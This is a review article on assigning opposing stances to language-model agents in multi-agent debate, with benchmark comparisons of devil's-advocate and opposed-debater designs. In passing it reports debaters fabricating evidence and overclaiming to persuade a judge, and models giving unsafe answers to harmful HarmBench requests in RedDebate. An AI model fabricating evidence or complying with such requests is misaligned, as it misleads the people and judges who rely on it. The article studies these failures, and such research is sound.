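# Assigned opposing stances and devil's advocate prompting for language model agents

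## What it means to assign an agent a side

Assigned opposition is a technique for group decisions in which one member must argue against the others, whatever that member thinks. Designers of AI systems apply it to groups of language models by telling one model to defend an answer and another to attack it, or by appointing a permanent critic. They hope the argument will expose mistakes that a single model, or several agreeable ones, would miss. The technique can fail unnoticed when it becomes ritual opposition, in which a member dissents because the procedure requires it. The dissent then can't change the decision, either because it is weak or because everyone expected it and discounts it.

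### Agents and debates

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, called the prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. An agent is a language model set up to pursue a task. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, lists reasoning, planning, memory and tool use among an agent's capabilities. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) points out that agents in debate systems generally exchange only text. These agents often differ only in the description each is given in its prompt.

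In multi-agent debate, two or more agents discuss the same task over several rounds and can argue against each other. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran a typical version in *Who Convinced Whom?*, in which three copies of one model first answered a question separately. In the next round, each copy received the question, its own previous response and the other two copies' responses, then answered again. The main runs had three such rounds. Some systems then take a vote. Others (38% of the approaches in the survey by Motger and colleagues) use a judge, which is a model, or in some experiments a person, that reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

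In the same survey, 81.5% of the approaches run all the agents in a debate on one base model.

### Why copies repeat one another

Copies of a model have the same weights, so with the same prompt they assign the same probability to every possible answer. Their texts can still differ because each copy samples separately. If the model puts 80% on a wrong answer, about eight copies in ten will give that answer and a vote will select it.

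Self-consistency, the standard baseline for debate, consists of sampling one model several times and taking the majority answer. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), a study of models that vote on behalf of individual citizens, sets out the ideal case. If each of $K$ runs errs independently, with probability at most $\delta < 1/2$, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most

$$e^{-2K(1/2-\delta)^2}.$$

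With $\delta = 0.3$ this bound is about 14% for 25 runs and 0.03% for 100. But in the actual runs, Claude, Anthropic's model, gave the same vote all five times for more than 99% of voters, so the extra runs added almost nothing. In the statistical model of *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), if errors tend to fall on the same cases, some risk of a wrong majority remains however large the committee grows.

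How often do wrong answers coincide? Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled models eight times per problem and computed the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ the number that give the particular wrong answer $a$. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, wrong answers that fell evenly on the three wrong options would match a third of the time. For a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights they matched 65% of the time, and 77% when the model wrote out its reasoning first. (Reasoning also made the model wrong less often, and in the overall accuracy of a vote the two effects roughly cancelled.)

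In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call some of these errors self-consistent, meaning that all 15 random samples repeat the wrong answer the model gives by default. In the model families they tested, with up to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors held steady or increased slightly as models grew, while other errors became much rarer. Errors also recurred on planning tasks in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026). When a Qwen model's majority vote chose a wrong plan, an independent run chose the same one in 24 of 25 cases.

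For open-ended questions, the evidence is more contested. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers per question from each model. In 79% of cases, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated texts score between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same prompt resemble each other even when they express different ideas. They found that 20% to 32% of such pairs also score above 0.8. They do not dispute that models' answers concentrate on the same ideas. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses included a river.

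Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more errors. Tan and colleagues report a more encouraging result, that a large Llama model consistently repeated only 9.6% of a Qwen model's self-consistent errors, but their measure is much stricter because the second model has to make the same mistake every time.

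Discussion does not obviously fix any of this. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models debate among similar agents as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value, so debate alone does not change expected accuracy. In the experiment by Batra and colleagues, debate beat a vote among independent agents by only about one percentage point in two models and by a smaller, inconclusive margin in a third. Debate also made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than when the agents reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds, and in longer debates three agents eventually amounted to roughly one independent opinion. Part of this is conformity, where an agent changes its answer because of what the others say, whether or not their reasons are good. In one model, 65% of the answers that changed in debate were already fixed after the agent had read its peers' responses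 but before it had written any reasoning, compared with 22% without peers.

### Four ways to assign a position

When agents share weights, the prompt is the obvious source of disagreement. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised the diversity of responses, which suggests that prompts can produce disagreement. Designers go further and tell agents to disagree. An assigned stance is a position that an agent is told to defend, whatever it would have answered unprompted.

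The simplest arrangement puts two agents on opposite sides of one answer or proposition. The affirmative debater defends it, and the negative debater gets a prompt such as "You are the negative side: disagree with the affirmative side and give your reasons". *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) uses wording close to this. Other systems imitate a courtroom, with a prosecution and a defence arguing over whether a news item is fake. To mark essays, *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) uses an Advocate that may discuss only strengths and a Skeptic that looks only for weaknesses.

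A standing critic, or devil's advocate, is a person or agent whose standing task is to argue against the prevailing view, with no answer of its own to defend. The Catholic Church once gave an official this role in sainthood cases, and Israeli military intelligence set up an office for it. An agent's prompt might read "Find fault with every answer the group proposes." Prompts can also make the critic quite extreme. In *RedDebate* (2025), a system meant to make model responses safer, the "devil" agent must always disagree, regardless of correctness, and point out flaws even when they are "minor or speculative".

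Unlike an assigned stance, a persona leaves the agent's conclusion open. It gives the agent a character, a profession or a set of values. An agent told "You are a safety inspector who has seen many projects fail" may well approve the plan. Motger and colleagues, who use "persona" more broadly, separate background and personality from stance for this reason, and they cite one study in which distinct personas alone did not reliably produce different reasoning.

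A designer can also assign an agent a starting answer, as in "Your answer is B; defend it in the discussion." One system in the survey gives the correct option to one debater and the strongest incorrect option to another. Each debater has to argue for a particular answer, which may be false, whereas a critic only has to show that the group's answer is bad.

Assigning an agent a side makes disagreement controllable, but Motger and colleagues note that a preset stance may impose conflict on a task that would not naturally call for any.

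### Authentic dissent

Authentic dissent is disagreement by someone who holds the dissenting view. The contrast between authentic and assigned dissent comes from research on human groups, including *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers. Designers of AI discussion partners now cite that paper, for example in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025). *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews research finding that people assigned to dissent can struggle to argue points they do not believe, and that their counterarguments are superficial or less persuasive.

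A language model's prior belief is the answer it gives consistently, over repeated and reworded questions, when it has no side to defend. Its dissent is authentic when it disagrees with an answer that it would also reject without being assigned to oppose it. Both definitions can be checked without deciding whether a model has convictions in a human sense. In a group of copies of the same model, the answer the group favours is usually each copy's prior belief, so an agent assigned to oppose it will mostly be arguing against the answer it would have given itself.

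What an agent says can also differ from what the model still represents. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activations of agents that had abandoned a correct answer to join a majority. In three of four models, the activations still encoded the intermediate fact the original answer depended on. When the researchers hid or removed the agent's earlier answer, this was true of all four. Representing a fact falls short of holding a view, but a transcript full of agreement may overstate how much the agents agree.

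### What an objection is worth: an illustrative example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 20 plans in every 100 are wrong. A colleague objects only when she thinks that something is amiss, and she is a fair judge of plans: she objects to 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. That makes 12 objections to wrong plans and 16 to right plans, so the chance that a plan is wrong, once she has objected, is

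$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.12}{0.28} \approx 43\%.$$

Her silence is informative too. Of the 72 plans that she lets through, 8 are wrong, or 11%.

If an advocate who always objects takes her place, all 100 plans draw an objection and 20 of them are wrong, so the chance of error stays at 20%. How much an objection changes the estimate depends on the rate of objection to wrong plans divided by the rate of objection to right ones. This ratio is 3 for the colleague. It is 1 for the advocate, whose objection therefore does not change any prior estimate.

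A judge can learn only from the content of the advocate's argument. Suppose the judge finds the argument convincing for 60% of the wrong plans and 20% of the right ones. A convincing argument then raises the chance of error from 20% to 43%, as the colleague's raised hand did. But if the advocate is so fluent that it convinces the judge equally often whether the plan is right or wrong, the estimate should stay at 20%. This is a concern with language models because their main skill is producing fluent text.

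A dissenter that is a copy of the model that wrote the plan would probably catch far fewer than 60% of the wrong plans, because it shares that model's errors. Dissent can also do some good apart from its value as evidence. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) surrounded a model with planted participants who gave a wrong answer, then added one more who gave a different wrong answer. The model conformed less after this addition, even though the new answer was also wrong.

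### Four tests of real opposition

If an assigned opponent can inform a decision only through its arguments, there are four things to test: whether it produces arguments, whether they contain anything new, whether they are good enough to judge fairly, and whether they are considered in the decision.

1. The opponent keeps its side. Role fidelity is the degree to which an agent's text takes the side that its instructions assign, and a concession is an agent's giving up that side during the exchange. A concession could be useful information if agents gave in mainly when the plan was right. An agent that gives in from conformity just leaves the group without an opponent.

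2. It raises objections that the group lacked. A judge who had already weighed a point learns nothing from hearing it again, and a copy of the other agents is badly placed to think of new ones. The comparison to make is with what the same agents produce when they answer alone.

3. Its arguments are as strong as a believer's. If an assigned agent makes a feebler case than someone who holds the view, a judge will wave through wrong plans that a proper objection would have stopped. In the example, the 60% falls.

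4. Its arguments can change the decision. They have to do so selectively, too, more often when the group is wrong than when it is right: an opponent that overturns good and bad answers at the same rate has influence but supplies no information about which is which.

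## Benchmark tests of two debaters told to take opposite sides

Questions with known answers allow a fairly direct test of whether an opponent corrects wrong answers without overturning right ones. Researchers can count both kinds of change after one agent defends an answer and another attacks it, although most papers report only the net change. Much of this evidence concerns a single system, which Tian Liang and colleagues released in 2023 and described in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, published in 2024. At least four other groups have since rerun the system or adapted its prompts.

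Liang and colleagues built their two-debater setup to fix a weakness of self-reflection, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer. They ran models through five rounds of reflection and marked by hand whether each new answer opposed the one before. A model rarely opposed its previous answer, even when its first answer was wrong, so they added a second agent and told it to disagree.

### The debate step by step

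The same model usually plays both debaters and the judge. The paper illustrates the procedure with a geometry puzzle. Circle A has a third of the radius of circle B, and the debaters must work out how many times A revolves as it rolls once around the outside of B without slipping.

1. Both debaters receive a shared prompt. It welcomes them to a debate competition, states the question and adds that "it's not necessary to fully agree with each other's perspectives", because the aim is to find the correct answer.

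2. The affirmative debater speaks first, under a prompt that simply asks for its viewpoint. It divides the circumference of B by the circumference of A and answers 3, which is also what the model answers when it works alone.

3. The negative debater reads this under a prompt that fixes its position in advance: "You disagree with the affirmative side's points." It has to give reasons and an answer of its own. Here it objects that A turns three times about its own centre and once more by travelling around B, which makes 4.

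4. The judge reads the exchange after each round. In its first mode it decides only whether the debaters have arrived at a correct solution, and if they have, the debate stops early. Otherwise they go another round, up to a limit of three. If the limit comes and the judge still sees no solution, it switches to a second mode and extracts a final answer from the whole transcript.

The answer is indeed 4. If A has radius $r$, its centre travels around a circle of radius $r + 3r = 4r$, a distance of $8\pi r$, and it moves $2\pi r$ per revolution.

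In one translation example, the Chinese sentence literally refers to eating up an enemy division. The affirmative debater kept "eat up", and the negative debater proposed "eliminate". The judge saw no clear preference after the first round and let them continue, then chose "eliminate" after the second.

The negative debater's prompt would have been the same if the affirmative debater had answered 4. The design depends on the first answer usually being wrong, or on the judge recognizing a bad objection to a good answer.

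A mistaken objection can still lead to the right answer. In another of the paper's examples, Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down at 3, and the affirmative debater gives her average speed as 2. The negative debater, told to disagree, first objected that nobody can know the average without the length of the hill, which is false. The exchange then turned to the fact that both legs are equally long, and the negative debater used this to work out the correct answer, 1.5.

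### The original results

Both puzzles come from CIAR, a set of 200 arithmetic questions that Liang and colleagues collected because each has an attractive wrong answer. A March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got 26.0% of them right by itself, 28.0% when it reasoned step by step, 27.5% with self-reflection and 29.5% with self-consistency. With the debate, the same model reached 37.0%. GPT-4, a stronger model of the time, scored 51.0% without any debate. These figures are now dated, and the debate's lead over self-consistency was 15 questions.

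The paper does not state how many samples it used for self-consistency, so it is unclear whether that baseline and the debate used equal computation. A debate on these questions generated 2.46 times as many tokens (words and pieces of words) as one step-by-step answer, which is about as many as self-consistency would generate with two or three samples. This count also leaves out the text the agents read, which grows with every turn.

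A second problem, the sampling temperature, could matter more. Liang and colleagues report that they ran their experiments at temperature 0, where a model almost always picks its most probable next token. If they ran self-consistency at the same setting, its samples would have been nearly identical and the vote would have added little, however many there were. Some later papers explicitly match the number of self-consistency samples to the size of the debate. *Remember and Reweight* (2026), for instance, gives self-consistency nine samples because its debates use three agents over three rounds.

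The translation test used sentences whose literal reading conflicts with common sense. Three professional translators scored the output from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced it. On the 200 sentences with an ambiguous word, GPT-3.5 averaged 3.14 alone, 3.43 with self-reflection and 3.78 with debate, compared with 3.41 for GPT-4. On 800 sentences with ambiguous grammar, debate raised GPT-3.5's average less, from 3.43 to 3.67 in one group and from 3.57 to 3.67 in the other, about level with GPT-4. The method closest to self-consistency, which sampled four translations and used a separate scoring program to choose one, barely improved on a single translation.

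Some evidence suggests that the negative debater added something new. Liang and colleagues compared the first translation with the later one in self-reflection, or the opposing one in debate, on a scale from 0 (identical wording) to 100 (no overlap). Self-reflection scored 19.3 and debate 49.7. The rate of translations that violated common sense differed much less, at 29.0% for self-reflection and 24.8% for debate, so most of the extra variety did not correct an error.

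The judge tended to choose the negative side. With GPT-3.5 in all three roles, it chose the negative debater's answer 104 times and the affirmative's 87 times, with 9 ties. With GPT-4 in all three, the counts were 124 and 67. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign of why debate works, since the first answer to a trick question is often wrong and the second speaker corrects it. The GPT-3.5 split is weak evidence of a preference, because a judge choosing at random would produce a split at least as uneven more than one time in five. The GPT-4 split is too uneven to attribute to chance. Neither split shows how often the judge chose correctly, and the negative debater also had the advantage of speaking second.

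They also had GPT-4 judge debates between the two models. GPT-4 won 136 to 52 when arguing the negative side and 120 to 77 when arguing the affirmative, which they interpret as the judge favouring its own model. But GPT-4 was also the stronger model, so the judge could just as well have been favouring the better answers.

### When forced opposition pays

A small model of the debate shows why trick questions are a favourable place to test it. Suppose the affirmative debater's first answer is right with probability $p$. When it is wrong, the negative debater finds the right answer in a share $r$ of cases. When exactly one of them is right, the judge picks that side with probability $j$. The debate then ends on the right answer with probability

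$$A = j\,\bigl(p + (1-p)\,r\bigr).$$

The crucial assumption is that an opponent facing a right answer must defend a wrong one. The judge therefore keeps a right first answer only with probability $j$, whereas that answer would have been final if the model had answered alone. The formula also assumes that the judge is equally accurate whichever debater is right and never gives a third answer.

Take $r = 0.3$ and $j = 0.8$, which are invented but not unreasonable. If the first answer is right 26% of the time, as on the trick questions, then

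$$A = 0.8 \times (0.26 + 0.74 \times 0.3) \approx 0.39,$$

a gain of 13 percentage points. If the first answer is right 90% of the time,

$$A = 0.8 \times (0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.3) \approx 0.74,$$

a loss of 16. The opponent and the judge are exactly as competent in the second case. There is just much less for them to repair and much more to break.

Debate beats the first answer only when

$$p < \frac{jr}{1 - j + jr},$$

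which is about 55% with these numbers. For a model that is already right 90% of the time, the judge would have to pick the right side in about 97% of contests before debate broke even.

The value of $r$ depends on the questions. If there are only two options, an opponent that rejects a wrong answer must choose the right one, so $r = 1$ and the accuracy of the debate is $j$. With four options and two agents that are guessing, the opponent of a wrong answer picks the right one a third of the time, and the judge does no better than a coin toss. With those values, debate lowers any accuracy above 25% towards chance. Trick questions avoid this problem because the model tends to repeat the same mistake, and an instruction to disagree steers the second debater away from it. If the model could otherwise solve the question, $r$ can be quite high.

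Some of Liang and colleagues' results fit the formula poorly. An appendix to their paper also reports gains on ordinary problems, including a rise from 87.3% to 92.1% on simple addition and subtraction. Under the formula, this is possible only if the judge was right in at least 92% of contests, even with an opponent that caught every error. The judge may have been that accurate, but it is at least as likely that the negative debater often accepted a right answer, since the shared prompt does not forbid agreement. In that case, the crucial assumption fails. The appendix tests compare debate with step-by-step answers and self-reflection, but not with self-consistency.

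### Later comparisons on ordinary benchmarks

If the formula is roughly right, the system should lose accuracy on standard test sets where models already do well. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2025), Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested five debate systems, including this one, on nine such sets with four models. They set the number of rounds so that each debate used about six model calls per question. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the opposed debaters did worse than a single step-by-step answer on all nine sets. The debaters scored 75.5% against the single answer's 80.7% on general-knowledge questions from the MMLU set, 68.1% against 82.9% on a commonsense set, and 51.9% against 72.9% on competition mathematics. Self-consistency did better than the single answer on every set where a vote was possible.

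The measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. When GPT-4o-mini answered the MMLU questions directly, without writing out its reasoning, it scored only 65.3%. Comparing the debate with direct answers alone would have shown a gain of ten points.

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran the official code on nine models and 13 datasets, sampling 500 questions from each dataset. Their comparison includes an ordinary debate among three agents without assigned sides. The averages below are percentages of correct answers on seven text datasets.

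| Model | One direct answer | Self-consistency, 5 samples | Debate without assigned sides | Opposed debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 51.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 38.2 |
| InternLM3, 8 billion | 60.3 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 58.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 65.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 60.1 |

The opposed debaters score lowest in every row. Too little computation is unlikely to explain this, because three rounds with two debaters and a judge can take nine calls, while self-consistency takes five. Debate without assigned sides does about as well as a vote, so exchanging arguments is not harmful in itself. The two debates also differ in their participants, though, since the one without assigned sides has three agents and the opposed one has two and a judge.

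Opposed debaters did a little better on image questions. LLaVA-Next, the weakest model in the study, answered 19.0% of them correctly by itself and 21.4% with opposed debaters. The formula predicts a gain in this kind of case. InternVL3 with 14 billion weights rose from 49.4% to 49.8%, and the other three models lost between 6 and 11 points.

Opposed debaters can lower accuracy even when a model's direct answers are often wrong. On GPQA's four-option science questions, Llama fell from 30.6% with a direct answer to 25.9% with opposed debaters, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 39.5% to 33.0%. If the opponent and judge had both been guessing, the scores would have been about 27% and 30%, close to the actual results. When a model lacks the relevant knowledge, prompting it to disagree does not produce a better answer.

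Li, Duan and colleagues conclude that the damage shrinks as the underlying model improves, because stronger models resist misleading arguments better. The two Qwen models fit this conclusion well, with losses of 12.9 and 1.7 points. GPT-4o-mini does not, since it lost 6.1 points despite being the most accurate model in the table when answering directly. The formula also can't sensibly explain the smaller Qwen model's drop from 53.6% to 24.2% on one arithmetic set, because even a judge choosing at random would have kept half of the right first answers, for a score of about 27%. The model may have drifted from the required debate format, which the study lists among the causes of failure.

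In a third test, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares single models with several arrangements of agents. Its adversarial debate keeps the shared prompt of Liang and colleagues almost word for word, and the negative debater again has to disagree and give its own answer and reasons. The affirmative debater's prompt differs by supplying an answer that the model has already produced, which the debater must restate and give reasons for. In later rounds, each debater reads the other's last message and is asked "Do you agree with my perspective?", so disagreement is compulsory only in the opening.

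They tested it mainly on Pangu, a model with 7 billion weights, with its built-in step-by-step reasoning switched off. Accuracy fell 13.34 points on hard arithmetic word problems, from 61.71% to 48.37%. It fell 4.35 points on grade-school science questions, from 86.86%, and 5.49 points on programming tasks, from 84.15%. If the first answers in the debates were as accurate as the model's answers alone, at least a fifth of the right answers to the arithmetic problems were lost in the debate, compared with at least 5% in science and 7% in programming. With $r$ and $j$ fixed, the formula predicts the largest loss where the model is most accurate. The actual ranking was the reverse, so the judge's skill must have varied considerably between tasks. Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the losses to interference with tasks that need precise reasoning towards a single answer.

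On the science questions, adversarial debate also used the most tokens on average of the four multi-agent arrangements, and its token use varied widely from one question to the next. In debates generally, with or without assigned sides, a few questions led to exchanges of up to about 70,000 tokens. An arrangement in which one agent answers and a second lists errors and revises used far fewer tokens and improved accuracy by 4.87 to 6.07 points on the same three tasks. The reviser is instructed to check whether there are any errors, and it can conclude that there are none.

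The study did not test adversarial debate with the model's own reasoning switched on. The other arrangements gave mixed results in that condition, from a gain of 1.53 points to a loss of 4.27. This is a gap because current models normally reason before they answer, and all the models in these comparisons are small or old by late-2026 standards. A better model raises $j$ as well as $p$, so under the formula opposition could still work with stronger models, but the judge would have to be nearly infallible once the first answer is nearly always right.

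### What debaters do to the judge

The debaters, as well as the judge, affect $j$. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, studied a task in which agents must say whether another model's response contains a mistake. Two different models argued assigned, opposing positions to persuade a judge. The models tended to err on different responses, so a perfect judge, siding with whichever model had been right initially, would have removed between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors.

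Chen and colleagues scored each method with a measure that weights catching mistakes more heavily than avoiding false alarms. On four of the six pairs of models, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone. Transcripts contained fabricated evidence, misreadings of the task's requirements and overconfident claims, such as calling a sound piece of work "fundamentally flawed". Because the debaters argued for opposite verdicts and only two verdicts were possible, one debater was always right, so the whole loss had to come from the judge failing to identify the correct debater.

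They also give a formal argument. Each debater in their model wants the judge to choose its side, true or not, and talk costs nothing. Suppose the debaters' messages carry no information about the right answer. The judge then does best to ignore them, and once it ignores them, neither debater can gain by changing what it says. This is an equilibrium, a situation in which no participant has a reason to act differently. In it, the judge's rate of error equals the rate without any debate:

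$$V_{\text{cop}} = R_0,$$

where $V_{\text{cop}}$ is the error rate in the equilibrium that is worst for the judge and $R_0$ is the error rate from what the judge knew beforehand.

The result shows only that the incentive to win doesn't by itself guarantee that a debate will inform the judge. Chen and colleagues cite two other studies in which competitive debates did. The result also assumes a perfectly rational judge, who at worst learns nothing. A real judge can believe a fabricated claim and end up worse informed than before, which is closer to what the experiments found.

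Chen and colleagues then told the same pairs of models to supply evidence the other had missed and accept points the other had got right instead. The average score rose above that of the better model alone. The new procedure also checked the debaters' quotations against the source text, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new instructions alone.

### Disagreement as a setting

The later comparisons mostly test whole systems against one another, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from instructing agents to disagree. Motger and colleagues complain more generally that debate designs have spread by convention, without systematic comparison. Studies that vary one feature at a time often leave out assigned sides. For example, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) varied single features on logic puzzles without assigning sides, and found that the strength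 and variety of the models mattered more than the order of discussion or whether agents saw each other's confidence. Two studies did vary the strength of opposition.

The first test is from the original paper, in which Liang and colleagues wrote four versions of the shared prompt, ranging from a demand for full consensus to a demand that the debaters disagree on every point. The debaters followed the strongest version closely, with a measured disagreement of 0.988 on a scale where 1 means that they always opposed each other. Neither this version nor the one demanding full consensus produced the best translations. The default wording, which says only that agreement isn't necessary, demands a level of disagreement between the two. Liang and colleagues suspect that debaters who aren't allowed to find common ground focus on winning the argument. The formula suggests a simpler explanation, that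 a debater forbidden to agree has to attack good translations as well as bad ones.

Longer debates did not help either. The judge usually stopped the debate after one round. When the researchers fixed the number of rounds, translation quality was highest with one round, but every fixed length produced worse translations than letting the judge decide when to stop.

In *Should we be going MAD?* (2023), Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the system on seven sets of multiple-choice questions, again with GPT-3.5. They call the affirmative debater the angel and the negative debater the devil. On average across the sets, the debate's final answers were less accurate than the angel's first answers. They attribute this to the devil's prompt, which makes it disagree even when the angel is right.

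The scores by subject match the formula fairly well. On three medical sets, a single agent's best scores were 60%, 75% and 76%, while the best debate scores were 58%, 70% and 72%. On four other sets, where a single agent scored between 27% and 50%, debate scored higher on three and lower on GPQA. Each figure is the best of several configurations for that method, which inflates the scores for every method, and some of the differences are tiny.

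Smit and colleagues then added the sentence "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" to the devil's prompt. This experiment is cleaner than most because the model, the questions and the judge stayed the same. On 376 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, accuracy improved by about 15% as they raised X. They then set X to 90% and ran the full MedQA set, which has 1,273 such questions. The system went from the worst tested to the best, ahead of self-consistency and Medprompt, a method that combines worked examples with a vote among several answers.

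On the counter-intuitive questions, the pattern reversed, and more disagreement gave better results. That agrees with the original paper and with the formula, but it is weak evidence. Smit and colleagues used 50 of the questions and made each one a choice between the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Guessing would score 50% on such a test, and the best configuration of every method scored between 48% and 56%. Also, with only two options, a devil that always disagrees ensures that the judge sees the right answer. A similar result on open-ended questions would be stronger evidence.

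The medical result does suggest something about how the devil was using its new freedom. Suppose it had followed the instruction mechanically and agreed with a random share $a$ of the angel's answers, whether right or wrong. The accuracy would then have been

$$a\,p + (1-a)\,A,$$

a mixture of the angel's accuracy alone and the accuracy under forced opposition. A mixture can't be better than the better of its two parts, so at 90% agreement the debate would at most have matched the angel. In fact it beat every single-agent configuration they had tried. The likeliest explanation is that the devil agreed more readily with right answers than with wrong ones, which would make its remaining objections informative. An agent that behaves like this hardly has an assigned stance any more. Its dissent is closer to the authentic kind, even though the prompt still calls for some.

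The size of the effect is uncertain. Smit and colleagues chose the setting using 376 questions that they describe as a subset of MedQA, so they tuned the system partly on questions that they then used to test it. The same setting carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral, an open model from Mistral.

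## Benchmark tests of standing critics, devil's advocates and assigned starting answers

In experiments by Smit and colleagues, the devil agent did best on medical questions when its prompt told it to agree 90% of the time. Systems that build permanent opposition into a group vary a lot in how free they leave agents to agree. They range from a devil's advocate that must reject every answer to agents that are assigned opposite starting answers and may abandon them as soon as the discussion begins.

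Adding a critic also gives the other agents more text to read, and often adds more rounds or a different model. Showing that the opposition itself caused a gain requires a comparison group with the same models and about as much discussion, in which no agent has to take an opposing stance.

### A devil that rejects safe and unsafe answers alike

The main tests in *RedDebate* use 400 requests from HarmBench that a model should refuse. In the devil's advocate version, one debater answers, an angel agent endorses the answer and adds arguments for it, and a devil agent rejects it. The debater reads both comments and answers again, for three rounds in total. The devil must keep objecting even if the debater improves its answer. Neither the devil's prompt nor the angel's mentions safety.

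On such requests, the devil argues for the safe answer only when the debater has complied. When the debater has refused, the devil must argue against the refusal, and the angel defends it. The debater therefore reads one comment on each side, whether or not its answer was safe.

The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for three groups of models, averaged over all rounds. LlamaGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, scored the answers. Its labels matched human labels on 87% of a sample of 315 answers.

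| Arrangement | Mistral, Llama, Phi | Gemma, Qwen, R1 | Grok, R1, GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 38.7 | 44.4 | 30.4 |
| Each model revises alone | 32.9 | 37.0 | – |
| Debate among peers | 28.8 | 34.7 | 22.9 |
| Devil and angel | 24.9 | 36.4 | 25.8 |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0 | 28.9 | 20.7 |
| Self-critique with written rules | 15.4 | 8.3 | – |

Compared with debate among peers, the devil and angel reduced unsafe answers by 3.9 points in the first group but increased them by 1.7 and 2.9 points in the other two, so the average effect was almost zero. In the second group, they did barely better than having each model revise its own answer. On CoSafe, a set of dialogues that approach harmful subjects indirectly, they never changed the rate of unsafe answers by more than 0.6 points.

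The first group's gain is also the net result of changes in both directions. In debates with the devil and angel, 14.5% of the steps from one round to the next turned an unsafe answer into a safe one, compared with 12.3% in debates among peers. But debates with the devil and angel also turned more safe answers into unsafe ones than either of the other two debate designs did, as one would expect when the devil attacks every answer.

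It is impossible to tell how much of this the devil caused, because the devil and angel always appeared together and *RedDebate* does not report a version with only one of them. The comparison with peer debate uses the same models in rotating roles, so differences between models do not explain the result. However, a debater among peers reads two other attempts at the request, while a debater with a devil and an angel reads two comments on its own attempt. No longer seeing a peer refuse could matter as much as having an opponent.

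The questioner in the table is a "Socratic" agent, which asks the debaters one probing question per round and takes no side. It had the lowest rate of unsafe answers of the three debate designs in every group. This is weak evidence that questions work better than opposition, because the questioner's prompt includes an instruction to look for risks and the example "Could bad actors misuse your proposed approach?", while the devil's prompt has no such hint. The questioner was also GPT-4o-mini, a different and generally stronger model than most of the debaters. When the researchers replaced it with a small Llama model, Gemma's rate of unsafe answers still fell from 34.2% to 9.4% over three rounds and Qwen's from 41.6% to 14.9%, but R1's fell only from 66.8% to 57.9%.

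The self-critique results also suggest that, on openly harmful requests, a critic is more useful when it is told what counts as a fault than when it is only told to disagree. In self-critique, a single model criticises its answer against a written rule about harm and then rewrites it. This beat every form of debate in the table on HarmBench, but did worse than the devil and angel on CoSafe.

A devil's advocate could also provoke failures for the system to learn from. *RedDebate* stores written lessons from unsafe answers and gives them to the debaters later, which greatly reduces unsafe answers. But it reports results for this memory only in peer debates and debates with the questioner, so it is unclear whether failures provoked by a devil's advocate would teach the system anything extra.

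### Critics on evaluation panels

Developers also use models to grade the answers of other models. In *ChatEval* (2023), Chi-Min Chan and colleagues used a panel of agents with different personas as graders, including a member of the general public and a critic. The panel did worse when every agent had the same role description. This supports using varied roles, but it does not show that the critic in particular was useful.

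Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, reduced the panel to those two roles. A "general public" agent, the evaluator, first reads two answers to the same question, scores each from 1 to 10 and explains its scores. The critic reads this evaluation, must make at least two critical points about it, and gives its own scores. Its instructions encourage it to reach a different judgment. The evaluator then keeps or revises its scores, and after three rounds its verdict is final.

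In a courtroom design with a prosecutor and a defender, like the one for fake news, the prosecutor argues for the same verdict in every case, whereas the critic's position here depends on the evaluator's initial judgment. The courtroom design also has a judge who has defended neither side decide the verdict, while here the evaluator rules on criticism of its own work.

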